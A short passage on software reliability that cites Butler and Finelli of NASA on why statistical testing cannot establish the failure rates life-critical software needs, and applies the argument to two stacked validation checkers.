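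Testing may not be practical for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical tests can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also rejected combining several programs and assuming that they fail independently, since experiments can't confirm that assumption at such low failure rates. The same applies to a validation layer. If two checkers each miss at most 0.1% of errors, multiplying the rates suggests that both will miss at most one error in a million, but confirming that figure would take running about three million wrong answers through both checkers.
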